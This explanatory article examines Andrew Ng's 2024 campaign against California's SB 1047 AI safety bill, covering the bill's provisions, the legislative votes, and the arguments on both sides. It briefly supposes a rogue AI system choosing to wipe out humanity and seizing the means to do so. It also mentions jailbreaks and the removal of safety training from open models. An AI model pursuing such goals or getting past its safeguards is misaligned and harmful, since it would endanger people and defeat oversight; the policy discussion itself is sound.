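# Andrew Ng's 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047 AI safety bill

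## The bill and the campaign against it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, was one of its best-known opponents. He argued that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly.

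An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, while others publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, though Ng usually calls them "open source". Much of the quarrel over SB 1047 concerned open-weight models, because a developer who has published the weights can't take them back.

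Congress held numerous hearings on AI in 2023. But Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, a Fortune article, that Congress had mostly given up on acting before the 2024 elections. That made California's bill more important, because many of the leading AI companies are based there.

### Which models and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), classed a newly trained model as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would have qualified. The bill's duties would have begun with the next generation of models.

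The bill also covered fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change what it does. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the two computing thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not lower the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation.

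The bill had a lower category, the "covered model derivative", which mattered a good deal to open-weight developers because the original developer kept some responsibility for it. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million but with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, the definition left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The original developer still had to test, before release, how later modifications might make the model dangerous.

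The bill's target was "critical harm", which a covered model or derivative had to cause or "materially enable". There were four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
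- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Under the bill's exclusions, a developer would not be responsible for harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm done by a larger software system to which the model had not materially contributed. The bill did not cover deepfakes, discrimination or everyday fraud. Wiener told Goldman that other bills before the legislature dealt with such problems.

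### What developers would have had to do

The first duties applied before training started. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping training and shutting down any copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

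The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm, how its tests accounted for later modification of the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a copy, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and give the attorney general the full version on request.

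Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. This standard, familiar in American law, requires the precautions a reasonable developer would take but does not guarantee that no harm occurs. A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but did not need a license or a state agency's permission to release a model.

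Starting January 1, 2026, the bill would have required an independent auditor to examine the developer's compliance every year, and the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them.

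The whistleblower section was broader than the rest of the bill. Developers could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about violations, or punish them for it. Employees had the same protection if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered and the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees for this purpose. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

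The bill also had two provisions on computing clusters. One would have required operators of very large clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, assess whether they meant to train one, and be able to shut down their work. The other would have directed the state to plan a public cloud cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups, if the legislature funded it.

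The attorney general could enforce the bill by bringing a civil action. The largest penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model just at the $100 million threshold. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. An imminent threat was enough for the large penalties, and the section on court orders required no prior harm, so news coverage overstated the limit when it sometimes described the final bill as allowing no lawsuit until a catastrophe had happened.

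A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a good protocol would have been strong evidence in a developer's favor but not a guaranteed defense.

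### From introduction to the final votes

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The analysis prepared for a June 18 hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the same vote count. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists later amended versions dated June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22, so objections from June or July concern a different draft from the one that finally passed.

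The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Of the 77 members who had answered the roll that morning, 13 did not vote on the bill. The public broadcaster KQED instead reported the vote as 41–16, and a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49–15.

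The Assembly had amended the bill, so it went back to the Senate, which gave final approval on August 29. Wiener's office reported the vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, while other tallies have 30 in favor. Opposition had grown since May, when only one senator voted no. The bill reached Newsom on September 9.

### Ng and his interests

Ng founded the Google Brain research team and is an adjunct professor at Stanford University, but most people who work in AI know him as a teacher. He co-founded and chairs Coursera, an online course company, and founded DeepLearning.AI, which offers AI courses and publishes a weekly newsletter called The Batch. Each issue opens with a letter from Ng, which let him directly address people who build with AI models, many of them software developers.

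He also has business interests in the field. He is managing general partner of AI Fund, which builds and backs AI startups, and executive chairman of LandingAI, a computer vision company. In 2024 he also sat on Amazon's board. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, a developer of large proprietary models, and the bill's rules for computing clusters would probably have applied to Amazon's cloud business.

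These interests partly conflict. Startups that build on other companies' models benefit when good open-weight models are free to download, while a shareholder in Anthropic might prefer less competition from those models. Ng's position therefore can't simply be inferred from his holdings, and he had long publicly advocated open research. His Amazon board seat is still relevant to weighing his case, and it was not always mentioned. The Batch disclosed it in a July 2024 news item about an Amazon deal, but a letter by Ng against SB 1047 in the same issue did not. The author's note under his later TIME article listed his other positions but not this one.

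### The campaign, June to August 2024

Ng's first letter against the bill appeared in the June 5 issue of The Batch, *The AI PC Arrives, OpenAI Used for Disinformation* (2024), two weeks after the Senate vote. DeepLearning.AI also published it separately as *Blenders Versus Bombs*. The letter introduced the dispute to readers who might never have heard of the bill. Ng concentrated on one objection, model builders' liability for what other people do with their models, and closed by asking readers to speak out against the bill.

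Ng published a second letter in July, in the issue titled *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*. He had read the current draft of the bill and went through it provision by provision to show developers why he thought they would struggle to comply. He again asked readers to join him in opposing it. Amendments in August removed two of the provisions he criticized, a proposed Frontier Model Division with its own board and a certification under penalty of perjury.

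Ng told Goldman, whose article appeared on July 15, that he had spoken privately with Wiener and given him feedback. He said Wiener "didn't say much" on the call and that the changes to the bill had not addressed his concerns. Wiener told Goldman that his door was still open and that he had already made significant changes in response to constructive criticism.

On the social network X, Ng reached well beyond the newsletter's readership. More than a million people viewed a post in which he detailed his concerns, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, though that figure doesn't show how many agreed with him or contacted a legislator. For the same story, which covered the Assembly vote, Ng gave KQED a written statement that summarized his case in a few sentences for a general Californian audience.

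Ng's last major piece before the veto was *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), which TIME published on August 29, the day of the final Senate vote. The legislature was nearly finished with the bill, so Ng aimed the article at Newsom, the only person who could still stop it. He acknowledged that some amendments had improved the bill but still called it harmful, and he urged Newsom not to let fear of hypothetical harms lead him to sign it.

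### Who stood on each side

Ng was one of many opponents of the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, and the startup incubator Y Combinator also campaigned against it. Prominent researchers opposed it too, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist. Several leading Bay Area Democrats also opposed it: former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, and San Francisco Mayor London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener. Eight industry and policy groups, including NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom, signed the letter published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

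The bill also had well-known supporters. On August 7, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, wrote to the state's leaders with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August. Three advocacy groups formally sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organization Encode Justice. Anthropic took a middle position, declining in July to support the bill unless Wiener amended it.

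Ng presented the outcome as a group effort. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, his letter to readers after the veto, he wrote "We won!" and thanked the experts, engineers and activists who had worked against the bill.

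## Ng's case against the bill

Ng had most of his argument ready before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His premise was that nobody who builds a general-purpose tool can control how others use it. He argued that if a law held the builders responsible anyway, they would stop publishing their models, and that losing open models would make AI less safe and protect a few large companies from competition.

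### Applications and technology

In November 2023, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, a letter in The Batch that month, Ng praised the parts of the Act that dealt with particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications or predicts crime. He objected to the reporting duties it would place on developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their software. He wrote that he and Yann LeCun had both been urging lawmakers to distinguish technology, such as a foundation model, from applications, such as a chat website or a medical device that uses the model.

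Ng developed the idea a month later at a US Senate forum on AI risk, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators hosted on December 6. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he compared AI to electricity, which has so many uses that it's hard to say what it is for. A model that engineers are still testing in a company's data center is technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers build it into software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. Regulators can then work out what they want from it. A medical device should be safe, for example, and loan software shouldn't discriminate.

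Ng counted chat systems as applications. By his definitions, OpenAI makes both a technology, the underlying model, and an application, ChatGPT. He did not object in principle to rules for ChatGPT.

Ng objected to measuring risk by the amount of computing used to train a model, as the White House had done in a recent executive order. He compared this to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car, and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender. He granted that people can build more dangerous things with the bigger motor, but said either could run machinery in a bioweapons lab or power an armed drone, just as a small or large model could give bad medical advice. SB 1047 would take the approach he had criticized, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

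By June 2024, when Ng wrote *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the electric motor example had become central to his case. He defined a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a specific implementation that meets particular customers' needs. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, electric vehicle, dialysis machine or guided bomb that uses one is an application.

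If a legislature made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use of a motor, they would be responsible for what customers built, whether a blender or a bomb, without having any say in it. They could escape liability only by shutting down or by making motors too tiny for most purposes. The law might well prevent some guided bombs, but the public would also lose its blenders, electric vehicles and dialysis machines. Ng thought this a terrible trade, since the good uses vastly outnumber the bad ones. A legislature can do better by regulating the finished products, because inspecting a motor wouldn't show whether a blender was safe. It can study the risks of blenders and set rules for them, and it can ban certain munitions outright.

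In his TIME article, Ng added the examples of a computer maker, which can't guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack a bank, and a pencil maker, which can't guarantee that nobody will write illegal speech with its pencils. He also stated his conclusion more cautiously. In June he had called safety a property of applications, not technologies, but in August he wrote that it depends "much more" on the application than on the technology. The August version is easier to defend, but it leaves some room for rules about the technology itself.

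### Narayanan and Kapoor on where safety lies

Ng credited the claim that safety is not a property of models to *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They base their argument on how little information a model has about what its user is doing.

Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, just as an ordinary work email would. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the model that writes the email has no access to either. A developer could be sure that a model would never write phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

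Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same problem in biology. Most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Even a model that refused to write anything false could help spread disinformation, because a user could add misleading context to its summaries of true news stories. They cited research that found true but misleading content had increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content had. They concluded that the main defenses against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, belong where attackers use a model's output.

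This supports Ng's distinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor made qualifications that he left out. They were writing mainly about misuse and thought their argument was weaker for accidents and bias. They made exceptions for a few kinds of content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, that are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They still thought it worthwhile to test models and train them to refuse some requests. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, goes further in defending model-level safety measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted outside experts to test the most advanced models for new offensive abilities, to give defenders early warning.

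They differed considerably from Ng on responsibility. They wrote that developers should, morally, bear some of the social costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, but that there was no legal way to make them do so. As a first step, they suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. Their account of where safety lies is compatible with wanting developers to pay for part of the harm.

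### How likely Ng thought a catastrophe was

Good uses can outnumber bad ones and still not outweigh them, if one of the bad ones is terrible enough. Ng's case therefore also depended on his view that an AI catastrophe was very unlikely. He told the senators that he saw no plausible path to human extinction, and he sketched a calculation for one scenario over the next 100 years:

- a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000;
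- other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100;
- the rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying the three guesses gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and he wanted government agencies to make such estimates properly. The calculation concerns extinction, but SB 1047's critical harms started at mass casualties or $500 million in damage, so the bill could have been worth having even if Ng was right about extinction.

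He took deliberate misuse more seriously. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, his letter to readers after the forum, he called it the main doomsday risk that deserved more study. A bioweapon attack requires planning, experiments, manufacturing and a launch. If AI speeds up a step that takes 10 percent of the effort, at least 90 percent of the work remains, and at the time Ng had seen no evidence that AI sped up the whole process much. The arithmetic is sound, but it only measures effort, and an attacker who has plenty of time but lacks one particular skill might gain far more from AI than a 10 percent saving in effort.

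Ng acknowledged that AI might reveal dangerous knowledge that is otherwise hard to get. In that case, he wrote, there would be an argument for keeping such data out of training sets. This would restrict how developers build a model, regardless of its use, so even Ng was willing to intervene in the technology if the danger was specific and serious enough.

Ng expected AI to help defend against cyberattacks more than it helped attackers, because defenders could use it to find and patch their own flaws. His main worry was a mismatch between attacker and defender, such as a nation state using advanced AI against a regional bank.

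### Liability for what other people do

In June, Ng attacked a draft of the bill that used the term "hazardous capability". He read this as making the builder of a large model potentially liable if someone else used the model to cause, say, $500 million in damage. He wrote that no builder could practically ensure that this wouldn't happen.

Ng's second reason, after the motor comparison, was that developers' safeguards were weak. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download an open-weight model can remove this training, and Ng knew of no defense against that. Users also kept finding ways to get harmful answers out of closed models, and he praised researchers at Anthropic for publishing one such method. Developers would therefore be exposed to liability even if they kept a model's weights private, and more exposed if they published them.

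Others had already made this argument against the bill. In April Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the lab Answer.AI, sent the bill's authors a submission titled *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He compared a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, whose makers can't prevent every harmful use either. If the law made such makers liable, he wrote, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create general-purpose tools.

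Ng's argument depends largely on whether the law demands a guarantee, a word he used several times in TIME. If it does, his conclusion follows. But the final bill required only reasonable care, which a developer can take even though misuse remains possible. Ng would then have to object that nobody knows in advance which precautions will count, as he had argued in July.

### Why the July draft would deter developers

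In his July letter, which DeepLearning.AI published separately as *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng called the draft ambiguous and very hard to follow. He said a senior lawyer in California's government had told him the same.

The draft required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which can lead to jail. As part of this, they had to analyze the critical harms that their model might reasonably cause or enable. Ng asked how a team of developers could work out those harms and swear to the answer when even leading researchers weren't sure what the harms were. Some developers would also have to protect a model and its derivatives against misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers, in ways "appropriate" to the risks, but researchers didn't agree on what would be appropriate. Ng expected some developers to hire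 expensive lawyers and consultants, partly so that they could later show they had relied on expert advice, and others to hold back their most advanced products.

He also worried about juries. A developer might release a model with safeguards it sincerely considers reasonable. A few years later, when views on AI have shifted, an aggressive prosecutor might convince a jury that the safeguards were unreasonable. The developer cannot know at release what that jury will think. *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, an article in Tech Policy Press, makes a very similar argument that because juries would settle the meaning of the standards only at trial, few developers, if any, would choose to release open models.

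Ng referred readers to Context Fund, a group that had been analyzing the bill, for more on reasonableness. The group's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* describes the certification as a statement about the future with no limit on the time or uses it covers.

Ng thought the proposed Frontier Model Division made the uncertainty worse. It would have had a five-person board with the power to set standards, charge developers fees and change the computing threshold at which a fine-tuned model came under its oversight. Ng thought such a small, unelected board would be a great target for lobbying and for regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the regulator that oversees them. A company that wanted to hold back open models could lobby for changes that made compliance more expensive, without having to get the models banned.

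Higher costs would fall hardest on open-source contributors. A company that sells access to its models can pay lobbyists, auditors and lawyers out of its sales, but many people who work on open models give their work away and have no revenue. Hardly any of them would spend $100 million training a model, so Ng's argument about them relied on fine-tuning, which small teams can afford. If the board lowered the threshold, even a small team might have to hire an auditor. Context Fund argued that people who build on open models faced another problem, because large open models would be hard to develop or use in California if the original developers had to prevent dangerous modifications.

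In TIME, Ng called the bill "less bad" after changes removed the perjury clause and added dollar thresholds that exempted smaller projects from some requirements. He still found it ambiguous and expected companies to need "armies of lawyers". He again thought this burden would fall most heavily on free, open-source software.

### Open models, safety research and competition

Ng told KQED that the bill would make AI less safe by making it harder to release models openly. Academic researchers can study an open-weight model directly, find problems in it and propose solutions, which is much harder when a company keeps the weights to itself.

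The examples he linked to in TIME support the claim only indirectly. One concerns security flaws in Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and another concerns a vulnerability in software for running open models. Finding such flaws is useful, but they are in the tools around a model, while SB 1047 was about what the models themselves might do or help people do.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more mixed view of open models. They ask how much risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual intimate imagery. They also saw a possible safety advantage in closed models, whose developers can search past requests for malicious ones.

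Ng also argued that the bill would hurt competition. He wrote that developers had built almost all valuable software partly on open source, and he cited the Federal Trade Commission's point that open-weight models encourage competition. In his view, higher compliance costs would reduce the number of these models and strengthen companies with proprietary ones.

He also responded to officials who feared that rival countries would exploit open American models. In *OpenAI Licenses News Archives, Generative Coding From Plan to Pull Request*, a May 2024 issue of The Batch, he argued that if democracies limited access to their models, authoritarian countries would supply their own instead. He wanted a child who asked an AI system about a free press to get an answer that reflected democratic values.

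### The lobbying charge

In TIME, Ng accused some makers of proprietary models of having "lobbied intensely" for regulations that would cripple open-source competitors. He named no company and cited no lobbying records.

He had been making the accusation since at least October 2023. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* he wrote that some lobbyists for large companies were trying to convince policymakers that large AI models were dangerous enough to require government licenses. He named no company there either. He explained the motive in his Senate statement, saying that licensing and heavy reporting requirements would "pull up the ladder" behind established companies. He accepted that many people who feared a catastrophe were sincere.

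Ng gave his fullest evidence in his May 2024 letter, where he said that opponents of open source kept changing their argument. In 2023, he wrote, the Center for AI Safety's "Statement on AI Risk" had alarmed Washington with the threat of extinction. When legislators stopped worrying about an AI takeover, opponents turned mainly to bioweapons. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation then found that the AI of the time did not significantly help people build such weapons, and opponents moved on to national security. Ng suggested in the letter that some companies were "possibly" protecting their investments in proprietary models, and in TIME he made the same claim without the "possibly".

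This is weak evidence of a hidden motive. People may change arguments because the old one was a pretext or because they learned something, and the people who worried about extinction were not necessarily the ones who later worried about China. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit that sells no models, although SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023) mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the center's statement. The commercial motive Ng described is plausible, but his charge was about AI regulation in general, and he gave no evidence that any maker of closed models had lobbied for SB 1047. Anthropic, one such company, had refused in July to support the bill without amendments.

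### What Ng wanted instead

Ng supported some regulation. In the July letter he said he would welcome a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, along with standards for watermarking and fingerprinting, two techniques for identifying AI-generated content. He also wanted more investment in safety research, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming often involves work on the models themselves, and Ng supported research into the technology's safety as long as the law didn't make developers answer for every use of it.

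In TIME, Ng cited two recent steps as examples of good regulation. The US Senate had unanimously passed the Defiance Act in July 2024 to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the Federal Trade Commission had acted against fake product reviews in August.

Ng had set out a broader program for the senators in 2023. He argued that rules should become stricter as an application's risk and reach grow, much as federal workplace safety rules impose more requirements on large employers than on small ones. A chat service with 100 million users would have to be more transparent than a research project with 100, and it could better afford to comply. Ng wanted government agencies, academics and journalists to be able to obtain relevant information from large platforms. He cited YouTube, which for years tuned its recommendations to keep people watching, when even its own employees were not broadly aware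 that this amplified hateful content.

To address catastrophic risks, he proposed giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies more money to hire AI experts, lay out how each disaster might happen and estimate its probability. In his December letter he also suggested requiring companies that manufacture biological organisms to screen their customers more rigorously. Unlike SB 1047, whose duties began before training, none of these proposals would have placed safety duties on a company that had trained a very powerful model but not yet released it.

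## The supporters' case and their answers to Ng

The supporters of SB 1047 thought the law could do the most good before a powerful model's release, while the developer could still test it and fix or withhold it. Most of them answered the general argument for regulating uses of AI, or other opponents of the bill, rather than Ng. Ng and Wiener do not appear to have debated the bill on X, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, replied to Ng directly.

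### Preventing harm instead of punishing it

Shortly before the June 5 amendments, Wiener defended the bill at a town hall alongside Ari Kagan, who worked for one of its sponsors. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on the event, Kagan agreed that the misuse the bill targeted was already illegal. But he said existing law would not deter a terrorist organization planning a catastrophe, and that by the time the state could jail anyone, it would be too late.

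This is a good reply to Ng's blender example. A blender maker wants to sell a legal product, so a regulator can inspect the blender and order changes, but a terrorist group won't submit its plans for inspection. Regulators could still act elsewhere, for example through the customer screening that Ng had proposed for makers of biological organisms. Kagan's argument shows that punishing misuse isn't enough, but not that the model is the best place to prevent it.

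The supporters had further reasons for starting with the model. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, debated the bill with Lekas in a pair of Los Angeles Times articles. Last pointed out that startups build their products on a few foundation models, and argued that testing those models would reduce risks across the industry without burdening small developers. Kagan also stressed that the bill covered few companies and required only narrow tests. Developers would have to do more only if the tests found a danger, and the added requirements would be proportionate to that danger.

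Lawsuits after a catastrophe might not make developers careful enough beforehand. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, explained that damages could exceed both a developer's assets and any insurance it could buy, leaving it too little reason to guard against losses that large. Weil wanted the bill to go further by requiring insurance and imposing strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

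In their August letter, Bengio and colleagues stressed that the bill had no licensing system or strict liability and relied on companies to assess their own risks. Large developers had already promised to take many of the same precautions voluntarily, but the four professors did not trust them to keep those promises given their strong incentives to cut corners. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies could still object, because they would have to pay for audits and lawyers even if the danger never materialized.

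The two sides disagreed about how soon the danger might arrive. Bengio and colleagues thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, Wiener (2024) cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt's expectation that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Anthropic, which gave the bill measured support after the August amendments, saw a potential for serious misuse in perhaps one to three years. These were forecasts and could not settle the question. Neither could the studies Ng had relied on, which found that the AI of the time gave bioweapon makers little help, because the bill was about the next generation of models.

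### Open models

In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a Fortune article replying to Fei-Fei Li, Bengio (2024) said he had supported open source all his life but did not think it good in every circumstance. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer prohibited this in its terms of service but could not take the model back. With much more capable models on the way, Bengio wanted safety checks before their release.

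He acknowledged that complying would take real work for developers of open models much more advanced than those of 2024. Weil went further, accepting that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development, but he thought this was justified to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. On a page titled *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's sponsors assured developers that they could openly release any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked specific, highly hazardous capabilities.

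The supporters agreed with Ng that the bill would prevent some open releases, but they thought it should. They disagreed with him about harmless models. Ng expected developers to hold these back too, because they couldn't be sure how a court would later judge their precautions.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus wrote *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* a day after Ng came out against the bill in June. He first argued that if a model helped cause half a billion dollars in damage and its developer owed nothing, the public would bear the cost, as it once did when factories released toxic chemicals. He joked that he would ask his insurance company to cover the first half billion dollars of anything stupid he did.

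He then asked whether the bill's requirements for annual reports, an off switch and safety tests would stifle anyone. He wrote that anyone who could spend $100 million on training a model could fill out some paperwork and run a few tests.

Marcus preferred to compare AI to explosives, which also have good and bad uses. The law regulates how companies make and distribute explosives, whom they may sell to and what they must report, even if no one has misused them. This shows that a legislature can sensibly regulate a technology as well as its uses. But explosives are dangerous by design, while a general-purpose model mostly does harmless work. A seller of explosives can also check each customer, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't once anyone can download it. Marcus would see that as a reason for caution, while Ng would say it shows that open models can't exist under such rules.

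Marcus was unfair to Ng in writing that he apparently objected to any mandatory safety testing. In his June letter in The Batch, Ng had objected to liability for other people's misuse and mentioned safety assessments only when listing the bill's contents. Marcus reasonably asked which requirements would stifle developers, since Ng did not discuss them until his July letter. Readers can check the criticisms in that letter against the bill's drafts.

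### Ng's objections and the amendments

Ng published his first letter on June 5, the day the Assembly amended the bill, and his criticisms fit the version the Senate passed in May better than the amended one. Both versions defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to enable one of the listed catastrophes in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that its model had no such capability and would not come close to having one. Otherwise it had to take precautions, and it could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

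A developer whose model had a hazardous capability had duties under the bill, and was liable for violating them but not for a catastrophe alone. Ng's claim that no builder could "ensure" against misuse described a stricter law than either draft. His description was closer to the May version, which let a developer claim the exemption only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The Legislature's amended draft required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. It also protected developers who claimed the exemption in good faith but wrongly, provided they promptly reported the mistake and stopped operating the model until they complied.

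Ng had a stronger point about open models. The definition included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts modified the model, and he knew of no way to stop people from removing an open model's safety training. A developer of a powerful open model might therefore have struggled to give even reasonable assurance. Later in June, an Assembly committee removed the exemption, and the bill came to rely on the idea of critical harm.

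**Liability for modified models.** The May draft was flawed because it treated a modified copy as a derivative of the original model no matter how much training someone else had added. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, acknowledged the problem in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, writing that anyone who released a model's weights could have become fully liable for unrelated models that others later built on it. The June 5 draft ended the original developer's responsibility once someone fine-tuned the model with more than 25 percent of the computing used to train it. Later versions replaced this threshold with a fixed number of operations.

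Ng's July letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, made the remaining responsibility look broader than it was. He quoted the duty to protect a model and its derivatives against misuse and unsafe modification, but replaced some words after "derivatives" with an ellipsis. In the final text, the words there are "controlled by the developer", and the Assembly committee's June summary includes the same limit. If the July draft had it too, as seems very likely, Ng left out the words that exempted developers from protecting copies that other people controlled.

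**Perjury.** Ng was right that the July draft required a certification under penalty of perjury, but he exaggerated the danger to honest developers. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a conviction in California requires someone to willfully state as true something they know is false. A sincere but mistaken prediction would not be perjury. Ng partly acknowledged this when he suggested that developers could rely on expert advice to show they did not intend to lie. Some critics still worried that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the provision.

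The August amendments removed the perjury penalty. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, says that the existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would apply instead. Developers still had to assess the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms their models might reasonably cause. Ng had asked how they could know this when leading researchers did not. The amendments made the consequences of a wrong answer less severe but left his question unanswered.

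Ng described the Frontier Model Division's powers fairly accurately. Under the draft summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the division could change the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027. Fine-tuned models had no minimum cost, so a lower threshold could have covered small teams. But Ng exaggerated when he wrote that the division could change the threshold "arbitrarily", because its rules had to focus on the models that posed the greatest risk.

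In August, Wiener abolished the division and gave its main remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency. The new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could lower, met Ng's objection about small teams. Calvin adds that only a person's own fine-tuning would count toward the threshold, so nobody would become responsible because of earlier users' training.

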